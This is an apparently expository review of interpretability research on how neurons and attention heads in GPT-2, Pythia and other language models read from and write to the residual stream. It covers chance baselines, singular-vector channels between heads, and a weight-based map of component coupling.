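Identifying the logical function a neuron computes also requires its bias as well as its read vector, and the examples don't include biases. The sums of token embeddings in layer 0 are still easy to interpret. Each position has only one token embedding, so "Chris" and "Kevin" can't both be there unless attention has copied one of them from another position. A neuron that reads the sum of many first names must therefore be computing something like OR if it responds to names at all. Neuron 2537 looks like a NOT, since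 it receives less input when either of two earlier neurons fires. None of the examples clearly shows an AND.

### What chance would produce

Knittel and colleagues report no control with random vectors, but we can estimate what a similar search would find among them. The target and the N candidates would all be random unit vectors in d dimensions. The search would select the k candidates closest to the target, and a would be their average cosine with it.

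- The dot product of their sum with the target is k·a.
- Each pair of them has an expected cosine of about a², because they share only their component along the target.
- The sum's squared length is therefore about k + k(k-1)a².

Dividing the dot product by the length gives

similarity = a√k / √(1 + (k-1)a²)

For 50,257 candidates in 768 dimensions, the results are surprisingly high:

| Random vectors in the sum | Their average cosine with the target | Similarity of the sum |
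|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 140 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The cut-offs barely restrict this search. About 140 of the 50,257 random vectors would have a cosine above 0.1 with the target, so even the last row satisfies the rules. Requiring unweighted sums also leaves the search a lot of freedom, because choosing 40 vectors out of 50,257 takes about 465 bits, enough to describe much of a random direction.

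The calculation assumes that every neuron can choose from all the candidates. In the actual search, a neuron could choose only from the candidates that had listed it, and Knittel and colleagues don't give the length of the lists. If each token listed only its closest neuron in the first layer, a neuron would have about 16 candidates on average, and the similarity expected by chance would be about 0.46. If each token listed only its closest neuron in the whole model, a neuron would have one or two candidates on average, and the expected similarity would be less than 0.2. The expected similarity for random vectors could therefore be anywhere from less than 0.2 to 0.8.

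Real embeddings also differ from random vectors because related tokens point in similar directions, even after centring. The tokens closest to a neuron's read vector therefore partly repeat one another, and each adds less to the similarity. But if read vectors lie in the directions where embeddings cluster, individual tokens will match them more closely than the random estimate predicts.

The differences between layers provide some evidence that the first-layer matches are real. A layer 6 neuron has about 74,000 candidates, counting tokens, earlier neurons and heads, so it should find chance matches more easily than a first-layer neuron. Yet at least half of the middle-layer neurons failed to reach 0.3, which an unrestricted search would reach with five random vectors. Either the search was much more restricted than that, or the middle-layer read vectors are unusually hard to match. If the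 candidate lists were similar for all layers, chance is unlikely to explain why over 80% of first-layer neurons reached 0.5. The middle-layer figure could still be mostly chance.

### Strong and weak matches

For neuron 2537, the reported similarity between its read vector and the sum of two earlier write vectors is 0.91. The best two of 50,257 random vectors would give about 0.21, or slightly more if the search could also reverse their signs. If the two write vectors are perpendicular, their cosines with the read vector must average about 0.64 (ignoring sign), which is about 18 standard deviations from zero. For neuron 1073, three vectors gave 0.72, where chance would give about 0.25. A census of individual reader-writer pairs is a way to find any other matches this close without building sums.

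The first-name neuron's similarity of 0.69 is not enough evidence on its own, because a long enough sum could reach it by chance. But the neuron's list is mostly names, and Neuronpedia, a website that describes neurons from the text that activates them, labels the neuron "first names of people". This label is based on the neuron's behaviour rather than its weights, so its agreement with the list is stronger evidence than the similarity. The list alone would be weaker evidence, because names have similar embeddings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the texts that most strongly activated random directions looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons.

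Neuron 12 in the first layer, at the other extreme, responds to names of news outlets and "TRUMP". Knittel and colleagues found no later neuron that it strongly influenced, but they noted a cosine of 0.07 between its write vector and the token "Greenwald". They suggested that GPT-2 may have overfitted to articles about the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the US election. For random vectors, 0.07 is 1.9 standard deviations from zero. About 1,300 of 50,257 random token vectors would match at least this well, so the match is not evidence of a connection.

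Their one reported intervention concerns neuron 1321 in layer 7. Its read vector resembles the combined output of two first-layer neurons that respond to different sets of words, such as "bring" and "relating". Its write vector resembles both the token "to" and the read vector of a last-layer neuron that seems to promote "to". Setting the neuron's output to zero lowered the logit for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

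This shows that the neuron helps to predict "to" in one context and isn't needed in another where "to" is also likely. They report only these two prompts and don't say how large the effect is. The intervention also doesn't test the rest of the proposed circuit. Silencing the two first-layer neurons would show whether neuron 1321 depends on them, and silencing the last-layer neuron would show how much of the effect passes through it.

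### Bundles in larger models

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits neurons' weights into token-related directions in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and includes random baselines. Its method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that score a few tokens very highly and most tokens near average. It measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for the bell curve a random direction would produce. After finding one direction, it hides the highest-scoring tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

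A language model then tried to match each text that activated a neuron to a description of one of these directions. It chose the right description out of five in 49 to 60% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Different directions accounted for different texts, as expected if the read vector is a bundle and the neuron computes something like OR.

Removing the direction that best matched a text also brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing other directions had little effect. The test's design partly explains this result, because the removed direction is the one most aligned with the stream for that text.

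Repeatedly taking the 50 tokens closest to the weight vector, then hiding them before the next round, did much worse. On 20 neurons in Gemma-2, descriptions based on these lists led to the right match only 4% of the time. Knittel and colleagues also started from the closest tokens in GPT-2, so their lists may not describe what many neurons respond to, even when the similarity is high. GPT-2's first layer is probably an easier case than the layers tested in Gemma-2 (4 and 18), because the token embedding has just entered the stream.

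Training seems to align neurons with the vocabulary. In OLMo-2 7B, the median kurtosis of the write vectors was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, with the largest increases in the middle and final layers.

The greedy search partly relies on neurons with a single role, which also exist in larger models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined the neurons that help a model choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Some middle-layer neurons tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, and some late-layer neurons tracked the same for the upcoming verb. But one neuron responded positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

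### A control for the search

Repeating the greedy search on altered read vectors, with the same lists and cut-offs, would show how much of its success is due to chance. Applying a single random rotation to all the read vectors in a layer would preserve the angles between them but destroy any match with the token embeddings and earlier write vectors. A stricter test would use random read vectors that are concentrated in the same crowded directions as the real ones. If the real read vectors still reached higher similarities with sums of the same size, the excess would reflect specific matches.

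To test for communication between layers, researchers could instead draw the same number of candidates from the write vectors of later layers. These share much of GPT-2's general geometry, but at a given position they can't have affected the neuron, because later layers run after it. If earlier write vectors matched a neuron no better than later ones, the match would be weak evidence of communication. For the neurons that passed, researchers could then silence the matched writers and measure whether the neuron's activation changed as the sum predicts.

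## How attention heads pass signals through small subspaces

Each attention head in GPT-2 reads and writes through 64 dimensions, but heads often pass signals to one another along only one or two of them. Researchers have found these channels in the weights and used them to control which word GPT-2 copies. The channels don't look much like VSA symbols, because their directions are fixed and several carry an item's position in a list rather than its content.

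### Two circuits in one head

A head's four matrices matter only through two products, W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K and W_OV = W_O·W_V. Elhage and colleagues call them the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. If x_i is the stream vector at the current position and x_j the one at position j, then, leaving out biases and LayerNorm,

score of j = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

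where the attention weights A_ij are the softmax of the scores divided by 8. The QK circuit determines where the head reads. The OV circuit determines what it copies from there and along which directions it writes the copy. If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the stream.

Each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. A head therefore has four 64-dimensional subspaces, one each for queries, keys, values and outputs. The part of a vector outside the subspace a head reads from has no effect on the head, and a vector in a random direction has, on average, only a twelfth of its squared length inside that subspace.

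The 12 heads of one layer could write to subspaces that don't overlap, since 12 × 64 is exactly 768. All 144 heads together have 9,216 output dimensions, so heads in different layers have to write to overlapping subspaces.

### Three kinds of composition

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one has written. This can happen in three places:

- **Query composition:** the earlier head writes at the current position and changes what the later head looks for.
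- **Key composition:** the earlier head writes at a position the later head might attend to, and changes how well that position matches.
- **Value composition:** the earlier head writes at a position the later head copies from, and changes what it copies.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, use key composition. In a text that contains "A B" and later another "A", a previous-token head stores at B's position that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to B's position because it follows an A, and predicts B again.

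Value composition, by contrast, chains two copying steps without affecting where the later head attends, so the pair behaves like one extra head with the OV matrix W_OV(later)·W_OV(earlier).

Elhage and colleagues measure composition from the weights alone. For query composition, the composition score is

‖W_QKᵀ · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For key composition, W_QK takes the place of its transpose, and for value composition the later head's W_OV does. The numerator is the size of the virtual weights between the two heads. Random matrices score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices of the same shapes.

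In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the score clearly showed key composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads. A software bug had made other connections look weaker than they were. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The score is much less useful in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that pairs of heads already known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

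### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

They solved this problem with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For an OV matrix,

W_OV = s₀·o₀·v₀ᵀ + s₁·o₁·v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃·o₆₃·v₆₃ᵀ

The vectors o and v all have length one, and the strengths s (the singular values) run from largest to smallest. Each part works like a neuron without a threshold, reading along one direction v, multiplying the result by s, and writing along one direction o.

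The decomposition depends only on the product W_O·W_V, so it avoids the ambiguity that made the Gram-matrix plots of attention heads uninformative. The write directions within a head are exactly perpendicular, but this isn't evidence about GPT-2, because the decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix.

The split helps because a channel one direction wide nearly disappears in the whole head's score. For a single part, the strength s cancels out of the composition score, which becomes ‖W_QKᵀ·o‖/‖W_QK‖. The whole head's squared score is the average of its 64 parts' squared scores, weighted by s². For example, if all the parts are equally strong, with 63 scoring 0.04 and one scoring 0.2, the whole head scores 0.047, barely more than the 0.040 it would score without the high-scoring part.

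### The inhibition channel

*Talking Heads* looked for such channels in the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which predicts "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues identified the circuit's heads in 2022. In the usual notation, head 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9.

1. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, detects that "John" has appeared before.
2. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the inhibition heads, pick up this information through value composition and write a signal at the last position.
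3. Head 9.9, a mover head, copies a name to the output. The inhibition signal reaches it through query composition and steers its attention away from "John".

Splitting the heads into parts made the connections stand out. Part 2 of head 8.6 (counting from 0) had a composition score with head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average of that head's parts. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part each, and head 3.0 had two that matched the inhibition heads.

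To test whether these parts matter, the researchers deleted them from the weights. They measured inhibition as head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-matching part of one inhibition head usually reduced inhibition by 7 to 14%, though deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. The drops are modest, but each deletion removed just one of 64 parts from one of four heads that do similar work.

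In the reverse experiment, keeping only the best-matching part of each inhibition head and deleting the other 63 reduced inhibition from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the part with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The strongest part of a head's output is therefore not necessarily the part that a particular later component uses.

Next, they replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a chosen multiple of one write direction. Moving one way along the direction from head 8.10 made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second. This worked whichever names were in the sentence. The head's attention didn't affect the replacement, so the signal could not have contained the name itself and instead means something like "not the first one". Random heads and other parts of the same heads didn't have this effect.

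Adding head 3.0's signal through its two-dimensional channel at a name's position made the later heads treat that name as the repeated one, and removing the signal had the opposite effect.

Interventions on a subspace can mislead, because an artificial change may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers swapped the inhibition channel's content between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead in logits and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work scored -8% and 0%, and a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel found in the weights therefore comes fairly close to the best direction found by direct search.

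However, a high composition score doesn't show what a connection does. The part with the highest score for head 9.9 comes from head 8.3, but deleting that part changed inhibition by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that fit the context. At "reading", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb, such as "book", and about 5% to one that didn't. Adding head 8.3's signal to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the word head 8.3 had attended to, but inconsistently and only from 9% to 12% on average.

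### A crowded space for list positions

If the inhibition signal is a position, it might also work for longer lists. *Talking Heads* tested this with prompts that list 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing one. Its accuracy falls quickly as the list gets longer, and it tends to choose the last object.

One inhibition direction was no longer enough, because moving along it switched head 9.9 between the first and last objects but couldn't single out those in the middle. The researchers then varied three directions together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most at each of 9,261 combinations. The three-dimensional space divided into one region per list position, with the first and last objects at the ends and the others in wedges between them. Each added object took a wedge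 from the same space, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and started to break up.

Setting the three signals to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that later heads can respond to more precise positions than the inhibition heads normally send. It doesn't make GPT-2 better at working out which object is missing, because the intervention supplies the correct answer's position. The remaining errors on long lists are consistent with a lack of room in the subspace, but other parts of the model could also cause them.

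*Talking Heads* found no comparable channel for key composition. It tested only one pair of heads, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, and none of the parts stood out.

### Finding the directions a head uses on a given text

The weights show which signals a later head could read, but not which ones it uses on a particular text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore decomposed the later head's QK matrix and combined it with the actual stream vectors. Each attention score becomes a sum of 64 terms:

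score of j = Σ_k σ_k · (x_iᵀu_k) · (v_kᵀx_j)

A term is large only if the current position has a component along u_k and the other position has one along v_k. For example, with σ = 1.5 and components of 3 and 2, the term adds 9 to the score, but it adds nothing if either component is zero. Two negative components also give a positive term, so the same pair of directions can detect two different combinations.

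On 256 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, a few terms made up most of the score. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, and kept the rest. This usually left 20 or fewer of the 64, and often just two or three. Ordinary text gave similar results. The terms a head used depended on its function:

| Head | Function | Terms it uses when attending strongly |
|---|---|---|
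| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | mainly one |
| 8.6 | inhibition | about six, the same ones across prompts |
| 9.9 | copies a name | a larger set, with some recurring often |
| 3.0 | detects a repeated token | a broad set |

The small counts are weaker evidence than they seem. If the 64 terms were random numbers with mean zero and their total were one standard deviation above zero, the same rule would keep only four or five of them. At two standard deviations, it would keep about nine. The recurrence of the same terms isn't conclusive either, because the prompts came from 15 similar templates.

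*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* has a better control, using another small model, Pythia-160M. During training, the scores of heads in the corresponding circuit came to depend on fewer terms, and one to four were typically enough to reproduce a head's preference for a position. This concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same, so it depends on which directions the head has learned, not just on a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values.

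Franco and Crovella found further evidence by intervening on the stream. They subtracted only the part of one earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. In nearly all the cases they tested, this made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, while adding a second copy of that part made it better. The stream vectors before and after each intervention generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so comparing whole vectors would hardly reveal the change.

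### Why singular vectors would match features

Singular vectors are a mathematical construction, and a model's features need not lie along them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* uses a toy model to explain why training might align the two. The model represents 20 features in 10 dimensions and has to reconstruct which ones are present. Without an attention head, the features settle into ten pairs of opposite vectors. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend whenever feature 0 was present at the current position and feature 1 at the other one.

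After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors matched features 0 and 1. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. The head has to give a large score to one combination of features and small scores to the rest, which moves its singular vectors towards the two features. The other features move away from these two because the reconstruction task penalises overlap. With 20 pairs of features in 50 dimensions, all the pairs still lined up with singular vectors.

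The toy model matters for the VSA account because it suggests how training could create near-orthogonality. The Gram-matrix plots of GPT-2 couldn't show this. But the toy model was trained with an explicit penalty for overlapping features, which GPT-2's training lacks. In most of the experiments, the head also had at least as many dimensions as features to detect. When it had fewer, some features had to share directions.

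### Signals with descriptions

Franco and Crovella (2025) stated the tracing task more precisely in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. For a head that attends from one token to another, they looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, without which the head wouldn't have attended there. They also found a surprising amount of coordination across heads.

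Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method. It needs only one run of the model:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the stream at each position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each singular vector of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
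4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

Most of the signals this method finds use a single direction. Its average GPT-2 circuit for the task with two names has 154 connections, compared with 639 under the 2025 method. Its circuits are incomplete wherever an MLP is involved, because it doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal.

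A language model then described each signal from the texts on which it was strongest. Head 9.9 uses different signals depending on the order of the names, although its weights and function stay the same. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

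The marks on "Kelly" are also an example of key composition through a narrow channel. This suggests that *Talking Heads* missed such channels because it tested only one pair of heads, or because it split the earlier head's matrix rather than the later head's.

### Heads as gated channels in larger models

*Talking Heads* found the inhibition channel in Pythia-160M too, where one part of head 6.6 carried most of the signal to mover head 9.5. The paper couldn't calculate query and key composition for models like Pythia that encode position by rotating queries and keys, because the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K. Franco and colleagues avoid this problem by applying an equivalent rotation to the stream vectors instead, which leaves a single QK matrix for each head.

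They traced signals in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters. They counted a signal as interpretable if a judging model accepted its description significantly more often for the signal's strongest texts than for random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2. The multilingual model mGPT used the same heads to solve the two-name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals differed between languages.

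Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, extended the idea to ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, though they present most results for Llama 3.2-1B. They treat a head as a channel with two gates. Information passes from one token to another only if the tokens match a pair of QK directions and the source token has a component along a direction that the OV matrix reads.

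For example, in one layer 11 head of the Llama model, the second pair of QK directions connects words about festivals with words about seasonal events, so a later "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween" and takes on some of its meaning. Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair of directions in the same head responds to phrases about where someone comes from, so no single label describes what the head does.

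They also measured how much each of 800 words changed the model's answers to 150 questions. Words with a larger effect, such as the names of famous people, tended to align more strongly with the key and value directions of attention heads, which would make them better sources of information for other words.

Cho and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions can score well even for random directions, so a high score isn't proof that a direction is meaningful. They also described only the three strongest singular directions of each matrix. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the directions that mattered were often not the strongest, so they may have missed many of the signals that heads use.

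Narrow channels between heads therefore also occur in models other than GPT-2 small, but the three-dimensional space for list positions may be specific to it. Larger models also lose accuracy as lists get longer, but more slowly, and *Talking Heads* didn't map this space in any of them.

### How the channels differ from VSA symbols

GPT-2can't create a new channel while processing a text, because the directions are part of its weights, whereas a VSA designer can add a vector for each new symbol. GPT-2 can only vary how strongly, and with which sign, it writes along the existing directions. The signal along the inhibition direction is encoded in the amount written, rather than in the choice of direction as in a VSA.

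In the list task, using a small subspace limits how many positions the inhibition heads can distinguish. A VSA with 768 dimensions could give each of 20 list positions its own nearly orthogonal vector. The inhibition heads instead use three dimensions, which have room for only three perpendicular directions. Neighbouring positions therefore have to be close together, and only about ten fit.

A head's OV matrix also differs from an MBAT matrix in that it has no inverse. It discards everything outside a 64-dimensional subspace, and the parts of it that carry the inhibition signal keep only one number each. That is enough to point to a word elsewhere in the text, but not to represent the word itself. This doesn't settle whether attention can attach contents to roles.

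The contrast with VSAs is weaker for heads that work with token identity. Head 3.0 has to recognise any repeated token, so it compares two positions along many of its 64 directions. This is much closer to a VSA's similarity test, in which every dimension contributes a little to the result.

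## What a map of every reader and writer shows

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses the weights of GPT-2 small to score every possible connection from one component to a later one, about 633 million in total. Most studies of communication inside GPT-2 instead start with a behaviour or a few components and look for the connections between them. The scores provide evidence that training moves some readers and writers further apart than chance would. Thousands of neuron pairs also match far too closely for chance to explain.

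### The coupling coefficient

Let W be the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which a later component reads from it. Wang's coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

For two heads, this formula is the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, with ‖·‖ defined as before. It also covers neurons, the token and position embeddings (which only write) and the unembedding (which only reads). For two neurons, R and W are single vectors, and C is the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

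The square of C is a weighted average:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k · q_l · cos²θ_kl

Here θ_kl is the angle between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's l-th output direction (their singular vectors). The weight p_k is the share of the reader's total squared strength in direction k, and q_l is the writer's share in direction l. Each set of shares sums to one, so C is large only if the strongest directions of the two components line up.

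The chance level follows from this average:

1. Rotate the writer's directions at random, leaving their strengths unchanged.
2. Every angle is now between a fixed direction and a random one, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, or 1/768.
3. A weighted average of numbers that each average 1/768 also averages 1/768, whatever the weights are.

Pairs of heads and pairs of neurons therefore have exactly the same chance level for C², 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036. What differs is how much C² varies from one random rotation to the next. If P is the sum of the squared shares p_k² and Q the sum of the q_l², then

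Var(C²) = 2(P - 1/d)(Q - 1/d) / ((d - 1)(d + 2))

and each pair's z-score is its distance from the chance level in standard deviations:

z = (C² - 1/d) / √Var(C²)

For two heads with 64 equally strong directions each, P and Q are both 1/64, and the standard deviation is 2% of the chance level, so small differences in overlap produce large z-scores. If two such heads shared one direction exactly and otherwise overlapped like random heads, z would be about 8, or about 16 if they shared two.

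### Head pairs above and below chance

Wang calls a pair super-coupled if z is at least 2 and avoidant if z is -2 or less. The table gives the percentage of head pairs in each group, with super-coupled first.

| Model | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
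| Pythia-160M, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160M, step 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B, final | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In every model Wang tested, only 2 to 3% of pairs are beyond the threshold on either side at initialization. After training, about nine in ten head pairs in GPT-2 small are beyond it.

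The avoidant pairs matter most for the VSA account because they are direct evidence that training separates what one head writes from what another reads. Any two random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so the Gram-matrix plots couldn't show that training had any effect. During training, however, avoidant pairs become more orthogonal than random subspaces are.

The separation also develops later than the coupling. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. In Pythia-160M, most key and query pairs were already super-coupled at step 1,000, but hardly any were avoidant. Much of that model's avoidance appeared by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. Avoidance took longer to develop in Pythia-2.8B, where the share of value pairs that were avoidant rose from 0% at step 1,000 to 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end.

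However, the typical separation is small. GPT-2's avoidant key pairs have a median z of -8, while complete orthogonality would give a z of -36 for one pair that Wang examined in detail. If other pairs vary about as much, the typical avoidant pair still has nearly 80% of the squared coupling of a random pair.

The pairs also aren't independent, because each head appears in many of them. A few directions that many heads write to and few read from could make thousands of pairs avoidant. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the subspaces of GPT-2 small's heads with random ones. Even for pairings that don't correspond to communication, such as one head's value directions with another's output directions, the spread of scores was sometimes wider and sometimes narrower than the random model predicts, so they advise against treating a departure from the random model as a simple significance test. Avoidance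 shows that training changed the geometry, but not that the change helps the model. Wang leaves open why avoidance is so common in value composition.

Neurons show no comparable separation. A single pair of neurons can't have a z below -0.7, because the random variation is larger than the chance level, so any separation would have to appear across the population. The population's cosines are no more tightly concentrated around zero than random ones, and the spread of the bulk is within 3% of the random value.

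In averages by layer, heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to be super-coupled with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 are mostly coupled with one another less than chance. The heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position embeddings more strongly than chance, and almost all other heads read them less.

Neurons in later layers read the token embeddings more strongly. The super-coupled share minus the avoidant share rises from 8% in layer 0 to 88% in layer 11. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so the late neurons may be reading predictions rather than the current token. This score averages over the whole vocabulary, so the low figure for layer 0 is consistent with the close matches with particular tokens that Knittel and colleagues reported.

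### Neuron wires

GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs in which one neuron's write vector could feed the read vector of a neuron in a later layer. Most pairs have cosines typical of random vectors, but a small minority are much more closely aligned.

| Absolute cosine of at least | Pairs predicted by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
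| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | effectively 0 | 2,066 |

The highest value is 0.89. Wang counts 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or above and calls them "wires". This census doesn't rely on a greedy search over thousands of candidates, which is the main weakness of the reconstructions by Knittel and colleagues. It confirms that close matches like those of neuron 2537 are rare but not accidental. About 34,000 neurons are in a layer that could receive a wire, so more than nine in ten of them have none.

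The wired neurons' activations were also more strongly correlated on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. We would expect this if the first neuron drove the second, but both could also be responding to the same words. Wang didn't silence individual writers to test which explanation is right.

Wires occur in all seven models that Wang mapped, from 376 in GPT-Neo-125M to 6,001 in GPT-2 large. Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 is even less likely to arise by chance.

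### Head communities and copying

Almost half of GPT-2's head pairs are super-coupled, so a score above chance isn't enough to identify a connection. To choose the links on the map, Wang compared each pair with others of the same composition type and the same number of layers apart. Wang kept only the highest scores, aiming for at most 5% false positives, which left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections.

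A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups then divided most of the heads into five communities. One has 30 heads, including the previous-token head, 4.11, and all five induction heads that Wang had identified from their behaviour, following *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The grouping used only the weights, so finding these heads together is a good sign that the scores reflect what the heads do.

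To test the community's role, Wang gave GPT-2 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, falls from 12.6 nats in the first block to 0.2 in the second. Wang then disabled sets of heads by substituting a constant for the values each head had averaged, and measured how much of this 12.4-nat gain disappeared.

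| Disabled heads | Copying gain lost | Loss of gain for random heads in the same layers | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| The whole community of 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the whole community was bound to hurt copying because it contains the induction heads. The fourth row is more informative. Removing either head 4.11 or the other 24 heads has little effect, but removing both eliminates most of the model's copying ability, so each can apparently compensate for the loss of the other.

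Earlier work had found similar redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced GPT-2's two-name circuit, reported heads that compensate when others are disabled. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy labels. Removing its strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1%, and each of three previous-token heads was enough on its own to support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

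Wang's result is similarly clear in GPT-2 medium, where disabling the community removed 93.4% of the gain and disabling random heads removed 2.0%. The result is harder to interpret in some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, disabling random heads in the same layers did almost as much damage as disabling the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, which is too many to call it a specialised group.

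Neurons contribute less to copying, and their contribution is spread across many of them. Disabling the 100 neurons most strongly coupled to GPT-2's induction heads removed 0.6% of the gain. Disabling the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons in the same layers.

### Deleting two directions

Wang also looked for directions in the stream that the whole model shares:

1. Add up how strongly each direction couples to every head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the embeddings, giving each matrix equal weight.
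2. Take the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals.
3. Of these, keep the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information.
4. Remove these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final output.

The comparison columns in the table show what happened when Wang instead removed the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text.

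| Model | Copying gain lost | Rise in ordinary text loss (nats) | Copying gain lost, comparison | Rise in ordinary text loss, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

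Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain in these six models. Wang left out a seventh, GPT-Neo-125M, because random deletions removed 60 to 98% of its gain.

Wang describes the two directions as critical to copying, but deleting them raises loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so the deletion damages much else too. With that rise, GPT-2 small's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about five on average. Disabling the community of 30 heads removed slightly more of the copying gain and raised the loss less than a third as much.

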